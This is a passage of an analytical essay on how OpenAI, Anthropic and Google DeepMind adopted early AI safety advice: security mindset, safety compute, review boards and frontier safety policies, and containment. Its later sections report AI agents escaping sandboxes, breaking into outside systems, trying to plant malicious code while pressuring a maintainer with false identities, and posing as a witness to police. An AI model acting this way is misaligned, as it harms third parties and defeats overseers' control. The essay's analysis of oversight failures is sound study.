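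Sutskever had voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever stopped working with the team. Kahn's sources said he had been the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Five of them thought the compute shortage got worse after the failed firing, but one said it had existed from the beginning, which would mean the team lacked enough compute even while Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder, led it.

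Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, until they "reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to work much harder to prepare for the next generations of models, including on security, monitoring and alignment.

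Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and had to keep improving their safety work to match the stakes of each new model. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they said it was fine if their safety standards delayed releases, and the company said it was redistributing the team's work. Altman and Brockman did not address the 20 percent in the parts of their reply that Kahn and Axios quoted, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

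Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some had a financial reason to be. OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened former staff with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the clause, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company was removing it. Even if it was never enforced, the clause counts against OpenAI's safety mindset at the time, because a company that wants people to look for flaws should not threaten to penalise them for describing what they find.

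More researchers left that summer. Fortune (2024) named eight who had worked on AGI safety, including the cofounder John Schulman. The article was based on the account of Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also resigned. According to NeuronFeed, Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that it had gone from research-focused to "more like a product-focused organization".

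Some of the lost authority moved to other companies. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike went to Anthropic and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so one of the early advisers now runs a leading lab. He has the political capital that Yudkowsky thought a technical lead would need, but he also has to run a business.

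### How much computing power safety gets

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research and development driven by AI itself took about 12 percent. These figures cover one week at one company, and some safety work needs many people and little compute. Even so, 6 percent is hard to reconcile with the idea that building AGI is mostly a matter of aligning it.

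Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and introduced new monitoring, which uses about 20 percent more compute. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was also 20 percent, but it was for research on how to align models, so the new figure does not mean that OpenAI has kept its promise.

Some people now want labs to reserve a minimum share of their compute for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one such proposal, by the AI Futures Project, and uses an economic model to study whether the compute should come from customers or from capabilities research. In the model's baseline, taking compute from customers early on lowers a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51 percent, and a 25 percent chance to 14 percent. These results depend on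 assumptions about how much a given amount of compute improves safety, which nobody knows.

### The case for learning by release

OpenAI's leaders had long had a different idea of how to make AI safe. As Axios described it in 2024, they decided it was best to put the technology into many people's hands, so that people could get used to it and expose its flaws quickly. Altman and Brockman followed the same reasoning in their reply to Leike, where they called for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, and put more weight on models under development than on theories about future ones.

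The history of the field partly supports this view. Much of the early theory was about reinforcement learning agents, so researchers who waited for the labs' language models could at least study the right kind of system. The Superalignment team planned to use existing models to study many of its problems.

A commenter on the Arbital article, who described his disagreements with MIRI as relatively mild, made a more careful version of the argument. He distinguished safety proposals that fail for basic reasons, such as making AI systems a hundred times as expensive, from those that fail only if one assumes the worst about the AI. He preferred to work on the basic failures first and adopt the security mindset once researchers knew which approaches were workable. He guessed that the same order would have suited the early days of cryptography.

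The drone company in Yudkowsky's example has roughly this plan, and he objects that ordinary use reveals only the failures it causes. An advanced AI may work well enough for its developers to relax while it still has a fatal bug, like a robotic car that almost always steers perfectly but sometimes heads off a cliff. Gradual release works if the failures of weak models resemble those of strong ones, and if the first serious failure leaves time for repairs. Chain-of-thought monitoring casts doubt on the first condition, because developers came to rely on it with earlier models and, according to Pachocki, it is failing as models improve.

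Another argument for building stronger models has little to do with learning from release. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Pachocki says the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other dangerous AI, though he rejects "racing forward at all costs". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that an automated AI researcher could do alignment research. Both uses depend on models that are themselves aligned, so a developer would have to solve a good part of the alignment problem before the models could help.

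### Whether anyone but Yudkowsky can apply the standard

Yudkowsky thought that people with only ordinary paranoia might not recognise anything deeper, just as executives without taste cannot tell which designers have it. He wrote that getting the alignment mindset into a new project "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares", though he made a partial exception for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He admitted that he had no "clear person-independent instructions" for improving, which he considered the most serious problem.

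If he is right, neither outsiders nor the lab itself can tell whether the lab has reached the adequate level. Even the people he trusted might not have qualified, because that level requires a technical lead who has already shown an ability to invent deep alignment measures. When the document came out in 2022, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their own past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to focus on.

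The Arbital article gives a better test, again from Schneier, which is to ask self-described experts what they have broken. Any technically trained person can check whether someone has a record of finding clear flaws in other people's proposals. A reader of the second dialogue described how a medical equipment company became fairly good at security. It chose an employee with a software development background, sent him to training courses and hacker conferences, and let him hire consultants. After some years he could judge the consultants' work. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that people can learn to recognise the skill without already having it.

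Outsiders can also apply the more concrete parts of the scale. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic show the ordinary paranoia of the "improving" level, at least in what they write. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for example, names loss of control as a risk and calls for a larger role for governments. Google DeepMind's safety framework is weaker evidence of the same attitude, because a corporate policy shows less about what leaders believe. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to reach the "adequate" level. OpenAI's safety team lost its argument over compute, and Anthropic's 6 percent does not suggest that the company treats alignment as most of the job.

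As of December 2026, these three labs have reinterpreted the safety mindset. They search hard for failures, as Yudkowsky recommended, but mostly in models they have already built. When they find failures, they add safeguards, whereas he would have changed the design.

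## Review boards for AI research and releases

Finding flaws makes little difference unless somebody has the authority to act on them. Some early advisers wanted review boards to have that authority, so they could examine AGI research before it began and stop it if necessary. The leading labs now review their models regularly, but most of these reviews come late in development, and the labs' own executives usually make the final decision.

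### The model of medical research

Yampolskiy and Fox based their proposal on the institutional review boards that oversee university research in medicine and the social sciences. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the proposal, similar boards would evaluate research that might lead to AGI. A board could put a project under supervision, limit its funding, or ban part or all of it, and it would encourage safety research.

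The comparison with medical research boards sets a high standard. In the United States, such a board must have at least five members, but only one has to come from outside the institution, so most can be colleagues of the researchers. The board gets its power from a rule that university officials cannot approve a study it has rejected, though they can reject one it has approved. Researchers also need its approval before they involve any human subjects.

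Others wanted a review board above the level of individual institutions. The American judge Richard Posner proposed a law requiring a federal catastrophic risks assessment board to review research in dangerous areas and forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival. Grant Wilson proposed an international treaty, in possibly the most detailed plan of the time. A body of experts would decide whether AGI or other research gave cause for a "reasonable level of concern". If so, states would have to regulate that research or even temporarily prohibit it. The treaty would also create ethical oversight organisations for researchers and a way to oversee scientific publications.

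Sotala and Yampolskiy already saw problems with such plans. A board has to know which projects fall under it, and Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt had pointed out that nobody had managed to draw a clear line between AGI and narrower AI. A board also has to know what to slow down, but building AGI might be too dangerous until researchers solve the philosophical problems of safety, or it might be safest to start early, while hardware is still primitive enough to keep progress gradual. Developers who see the rules as a hindrance may follow only the letter of the rules, so supporters of regulation might have to convince people in the field as well as governments.

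### Three early boards

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board because DeepMind's founders had asked for one. Google never disclosed who sat on it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it reviewed anything.

In March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it. The council never held a meeting, and it would have had no power to stop a project.

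Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review their most capable models before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's required approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it in 2024.

### How a frontier safety policy works

Since 2023, most review at the labs has followed a frontier safety policy, an idea METR introduced that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more made the same promise later.

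A policy starts from capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make severe harm much more likely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two thresholds for each danger OpenAI tracks. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Google DeepMind sets its own thresholds for misuse, for AI that speeds up AI research, and for misaligned models.

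The lab then evaluates the model, and has to draw out everything it can do, because a weak test could make a dangerous model look harmless. OpenAI therefore treats one-time test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it complies with Californian and European law. It has also treated models as over a threshold only because it could not rule out that they were.

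If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have strong security while developing it and, in most cases, safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it had not yet worked out the safeguards for Critical models, and it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had.

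OpenAI first faced this rule in August 2026. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra and was pausing some of the work on it. Eleven days later, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold and would need stronger safeguards. It later released the model.

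This is a clear case of a lab slowing down as a model approached a published threshold, but the threshold was not the only reason. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names both events as signs of growing risk. OpenAI also seems to have paused only part of the work, although its framework refers to halting further development. OpenAI itself decided which safeguards were enough to continue.

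METR compared twelve company policies and found that nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft had both, while xAI had conditions only for halting a release. METR reviewed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten.

### Who makes the decision

OpenAI created its Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, quotes a passage saying that the group would send its reports to the company's leaders and board at the same time. This made it harder for the leaders to keep a warning from the board. The leaders made the decision, but the board could reverse it.

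Under the 2025 version, the group can recommend steps such as approving a release, running more tests or strengthening protections, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice. The group relies on the preparedness team for much of its evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

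OpenAI's board formed its own Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the month Sutskever and Leike resigned. According to CIO Dive, four directors led it, including Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. The heads of several technical teams were also members. In September 2024, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become independent, with Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. The committee oversees major releases and can delay one until the company has addressed its concerns.

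Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether development and release plans can go ahead. Every three to six months the company writes a Risk Report on its models, and they also judge whether its assessment is adequate. They then share the report and their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

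The trust is the most unusual of these bodies. Its members hold no equity in Anthropic and are independent of its managers and investors, as Anthropic (2026) wrote when the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. The trust can choose a majority of the company's directors, but it has a direct say over models only in particular cases. For example, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report when Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. A check is sensible here because a company in a race will find that argument tempting.

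Google DeepMind has two internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind cofounder Shane Legg, works on extreme risks from more powerful systems.

| Body | What it reviews | Stage | Who sits on it | Who can overrule it | Known delay or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Threat models, test results, safeguards | Before release; during development for Critical models | Internal safety leaders | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI paused some Astra work in August 2026 |
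| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Major releases, leadership's safety decisions | Mainly before release | Directors; Kolter became chair in 2024 | The full board | None known |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer, with the chief executive | Risk Reports, development and release plans, major contracts | Development and release | One member of staff and the chief executive | The board and the trust, if the case relies on marginal risk | None in the policy's change log |
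| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports, choice of external reviewers | Usually after the decision | Trustees without equity, including Bernanke | The two decision-makers, except where the trust must approve | None known |
| Google DeepMind: Responsibility and Safety Council, AGI Safety Council | Research, projects, collaborations, extreme risks | From research to release | Executives and senior staff | Company leadership | None known |

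A board may well delay a model in private, so the last column probably understates what these boards do. Because such decisions can stay private, outsiders also have almost no evidence that any board has ever refused something its company wanted.

Anthropic also has a few checks that do not depend on a board. It must show the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, who can report violations of the policy anonymously. About once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, though not of whether its decisions were right. An outside review of the Risk Report is required only if the trust asks for one, or if Anthropic has a model capable of automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

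### How the commitments have changed since 2023

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed it not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic kept this commitment but made the rules more flexible. It extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six and no longer required the board to approve the tests in advance. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk and, to its credit, published them.

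In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models, so that it no longer had to protect their weights against sophisticated insiders. It first applied that standard about a week later, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question depended mostly on other things, such as users getting around a model's restrictions, but the timing of the change still invites suspicion.

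The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its unconditional commitment. It reasoned that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. In other cases, it says only that it would "strongly consider pausing." Those cases include the one that worried the early advisers most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless.

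Other changes have made the policy stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the new Risk Reports let Anthropic say when it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptable, even if it decides to proceed. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

OpenAI has also loosened some of its rules and tightened others. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological dangers, and a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, from its main tracked categories to subjects for further research. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. But the framework it wrote for legal purposes in May 2026 covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was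 rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because the document no longer suited the systems the company was building. By then, monitoring had become compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The model that broke into Hugging Face had run without monitoring because, according to Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

### Later reviews with less power

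As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reinterpreted the recommendation to set up review boards. All three review dangerous work and have procedures for restricting it, but they changed when reviews happen and how much power reviewers have.

Yampolskiy and Fox wanted a board to screen research before it started. The labs mostly review existing models, often when they are nearly ready for release. They have good reason to, because nobody knows exactly what a language model will be able to do until it has been trained. A board that read a proposal in 2018 to train a better next-word predictor would probably have found nothing to forbid. But a model can do harm before its release, as the Hugging Face breach showed, and once a lab has spent a fortune training it, executives have a strong reason to release it.

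The change in the boards' power matters more. Compared with Posner's federal board or Wilson's treaty, the labs replaced outsiders with employees, but medical boards also consist largely of employees. Medical boards work because their institutions cannot approve what they reject. At OpenAI, leaders can release a model against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, and only the company's board can stop them. Anthropic comes closer to the medical model, because the Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve important decisions alongside the chief executive. But the officer is a single employee, and the trustees, who have real independence, usually hear about a decision after it is made.

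In 2026, some reviews began to move to earlier stages of a model's development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those written by aviation and nuclear power companies. OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star", so it is only a stated intention for now. Anthropic has gone further in practice. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models and describes how the company reviews a model before its own staff start using it. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council may be the closest to the original idea, because it reviews research projects as well as models, but the lab publishes little about the council's decisions.

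### Whether thresholds bind better than a committee

A lab could defend its policy by arguing that a threshold written in advance restrains it better than a committee would. A committee under commercial pressure can find a reason to approve almost anything, and outsiders rarely see its discussions. With a published threshold, employees, journalists and competitors can compare the lab's actions with its promises. Thresholds also avoid the problem Goertzel and Pitt raised, because a lab can test whether a model automates cyberattacks without first deciding whether it counts as AGI.

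The Astra case supports this defence. OpenAI slowed work on its next flagship model, at some commercial cost, after finding that the model might have reached a threshold the company had set more than a year earlier. None of the early boards is known to have done anything similar.

But the argument only works if the threshold stays fixed and someone can tell when a model crosses it. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how difficult this is. In February 2026, two weeks before replacing the whole policy that contained the threshold, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

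The new threshold covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also covers a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each tripled in a normal year, effective scale would grow 9-fold. At double the pace, developers would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold increase. Anthropic clarified this definition in April and revised it in July to exclude a steady or slowing pace, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

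A company that redefines a threshold as its models approach it uses much the same discretion as a committee, even if each revision was an improvement. Anthropic has also deliberately moved away from fixed rules, because it found that listing exact safeguards for future models was too rigid. It now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. Somebody has to judge whether that argument is strong, which is the job of a review board.

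Thresholds are therefore useful for deciding when a review must happen, but labs still need reviewers who can say no. Thresholds also bind a lab only as long as its leaders cannot change them alone. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This is only a partial safeguard, since the board approved the February rewrite, the biggest loosening so far, under much the same arrangement.

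### Review by governments

Posner and Wilson wanted public bodies to have the final say. Britain and the United States have since set up institutes that test frontier models, often before release, as both did with GPT-5.5. Labs get expert testers who are financially independent of them, and the public gets some assurance that a company's own tests are not the only ones. But the institutes work by agreement with the labs and have no power of their own to forbid a release, so the lab decides what to do if an institute finds something alarming.

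OpenAI and Anthropic now want governments to do more. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for legislation and argues that safety depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

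People disagree about how much power officials should have. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). It would also have overridden some state laws, a part Anthropic promised to rewrite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the draft as a variation on the Frontier Act, another proposed federal law, and says it was stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have replaced so much state law.

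Anthropic describes a stronger system in its own policy. It writes that the best way to put its safety recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. A developer would have to make its case first, as a researcher does before a medical board, whereas the leaked draft would require the government to prove the danger when a catastrophe was already imminent.

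## Isolating AI systems from the outside world

Much of the appeal of boxing an AI system, or isolating it from the outside world, was that the system could do little damage while reviewers decided whether it was dangerous. The labs still box their models for some purposes, but they also sell agents that are useful mainly because they can reach the internet. In 2026 several models took unauthorised actions on real websites and servers.

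### What the early authors expected of a box

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) presented containment as a temporary way to test an AGI while its developers worked on a more durable solution, such as a system that learns human values and accepts correction. Such a system would not need containment, but experience with software suggested that nobody would build it correctly on the first attempt. Containment would protect the test as well as the public, because an unsafe AGI would have reasons to falsify results and tamper with whatever monitored it. The paper sorted containment into light, medium and heavy grades by the burden on developers, and forecast that developers under competition would accept only the less burdensome ones.

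The people guarding a boxed AI were another weak point. Yudkowsky had played the AI in text conversations and persuaded some of the people playing guards to let him out. These were informal games with a handful of players, and he kept the conversations secret, so they prove little more than that a clever person can sometimes talk a guard into it.

A stricter idea was to let the AI do nothing except answer questions. Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined such "oracles" in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. People act on the answers, so an oracle can do harm through them. Its owners could reduce this danger by limiting how much it says. Twenty yes-or-no answers carry at most 20 bits, enough for only about a million (2²⁰) different messages, which leaves little room for manipulation. A 2,000-character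 page of English carries very roughly 2,000 bits. The limit also makes the oracle less useful, because a page could contain a proof or a working program, while twenty bits help only someone who already knows which questions to ask.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler instead proposed limiting what each AI system does. He described specialised AI tools as services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. A translation service needs extensive knowledge of language but no long-term plans about the world, and it stops once it has delivered the text. Drexler thought that services could even improve AI, because AI research also consists of tasks, such as proposing a design or testing one. He accepted that somebody might still build an agent that pursues its own goals for years.

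### From answering questions to spending money

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it resembled an oracle in one respect, because it answered in text from what it had learned in training and could not look anything up. But the early authors had imagined a few carefully trained people questioning an oracle, and millions of people were soon using ChatGPT.

OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to the web in March 2023. Its announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), described add-ons that let the model browse, run code and use other companies' services, such as travel booking. OpenAI acknowledged that plugins might take harmful or unintended actions, and kept some limits. The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and the code ran in a firewalled environment. These limits were roughly what Babcock and his co-authors meant by light containment.

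Labs loosened the limits as their models improved. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that filled in forms and ordered groceries in its own browser, though it was supposed to ask the user before completing an order. Google DeepMind released a Gemini model for operating browsers in October 2025.

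By late 2026 such agents were consumer products. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web on their own initiative, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in October that its rival agent, Muse, had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). An agent with access to someone's email can contact anyone with an address, so it has almost no isolation from the outside world.

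### Why agents outcompete isolated tools

Sotala and Yampolskiy anticipated the commercial pressure against isolation. They argued that once a machine does a job as well as a person and costs less, its owners have a strong incentive to let it do the job. Automation is cheaper still when one system can learn many jobs without re-engineering. Using an oracle forfeits much of this saving, because a person has to carry out its recommendations.

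Suppose a job takes 60 steps and a model needs five seconds to work out each one. If the model is isolated, a person has to carry out the steps, and at a minute each the job takes 65 minutes. An agent that carries out its own steps almost instantly finishes in five minutes. With a model twice as fast, those times fall to 62.5 and 2.5 minutes, so the relative advantage of letting the model act grows as models improve.

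Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents may also give better answers, because they can choose what to look up, which experiment to run and how long to keep working on a problem. For instance, a model that can run the program it writes can see the error message and try again, instead of guessing whether the program works. A company that isolates its model therefore sells a product that is slower and, for many purposes, less capable.

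The same speed makes agents hard to supervise. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that even the narrow AI of their day sometimes did harm before a human supervisor could react, and cited the role of rapid automated trading in the 2010 stock market "flash crash". If a person has to approve every step, the agent loses most of its advantage over the tool.

Isolation is still possible, but by this argument companies will accept it where it is a small burden and drop it where it would lose them customers. That is close to the 2017 forecast and to what happened. Drexler's proposal fared somewhat better, because many agents do work on bounded jobs, such as fixing one bug. But giving an agent a bounded job does not guarantee that it will stay within expected methods. The agents that caused trouble in 2026 mostly had small, well-defined tasks, and they went far beyond what their developers expected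 in order to complete them.

### Sandboxes for tests and locks on the weights

AI labs have isolated their systems most consistently during testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company typically trains and tests models in sandboxes separated from its production systems. Since developing Claude Mythos Preview, it has also used its own models to look for weaknesses in those sandboxes.

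Labs also try to keep people from stealing their models' weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards, and the lab cannot take the copy back. RAND, a research organisation, published a five-level scale for this kind of security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and level 5 is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

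| Lab | Stated security level | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Level 3 on its own scale, for Claude Opus 4 | Theft by most attackers, including criminal groups, but not by sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target the company |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High", for models that reach its High threshold | Strong security during development; OpenAI had yet to specify a level for Critical models |
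| Google DeepMind, 2025 | RAND levels 2 to 4, depending on the model's abilities | Level 2 for models that give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, 3 for greatly accelerating AI research, 4 for automating it |

These are written policies, and outsiders can check little about how labs carry them out. The levels also vary by model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers both Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but only Opus 4 got level 3.

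Protecting a model's weights from theft is different from boxing the model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic was limiting the rate at which data can leave the computers that hold the weights. This slows theft because weights are very large files. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and only one megabyte can leave each second, copying them would take more than eleven days, which gives the security team time to notice. But a model can misbehave on a website without copying its weights. A short message to a stranger is less than a kilobyte and would pass the same limit in about a thousandth of a second.

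Security against theft and security against misbehaving models have started to overlap. In August 2026 Anthropic listed its own models "hacking out of Anthropic systems" as a risk alongside the theft of weights. It had already set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which works against both threats, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The company began this work before the incidents that made the danger from misbehaving models obvious.

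### What models did outside their tests in 2026

One of the most serious incidents happened in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in total, in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The researchers left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see the models' full abilities. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope.

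Seventeen of these came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used false identities to pressure the person responsible for approving it, who refused. The separation between runs also failed, because some agents left accounts and materials online that later agents found and used.

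The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July because of unusual network traffic, and AISI then stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being vigilant.

AISI had given the agents internet access, and none of them broke out of its sandbox. It had judged the risk of giving access acceptable for earlier models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough. AISI now requires a reason for turning internet access on, and it is building finer network controls and checking that its tasks have a permitted solution. A mistake in the instructions had led some agents to conclude wrongly that their tasks had no permitted solution, while others had everything they needed and still went beyond what was permitted.

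Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The outside partner that built the tests told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of test runs, but did not notice the fourth, from January, until August. A later search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious, which suggests that such cases are rare, though the delay in finding the fourth suggests that Anthropic can be slow to notice them.

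The clearest failure of isolation was at OpenAI, where the model that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a sandbox the company had sealed. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that OpenAI had disclosed two more cases of models escaping their tests.

In October Anthropic published more cases, most of them milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server without permission, getting around restrictions on access to data, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. OpenAI's 2023 browser could not have submitted the form. Some of the websites in these cases belonged to US government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku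 4.5 posed as a witness in a tip about a homicide that it sent to a local police department. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It briefed the White House and notified each agency.

### What the labs changed, and what they could not

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules, and adopted them itself. Cybersecurity tests should run without internet access by default. Before a test, the tester should confirm that the sandbox is closed, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and check that the task is solvable. These rules are much closer to the early advice than Anthropic's previous practice. It admitted that it had largely relied on the test environment being set up correctly. In October it went further and cut off live web access for its internal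 evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

AI systems are harder to isolate when they do ordinary work, because many tasks require web access. For such work, the labs rely more on monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had built systems that can interrupt a model when it behaves suspiciously.

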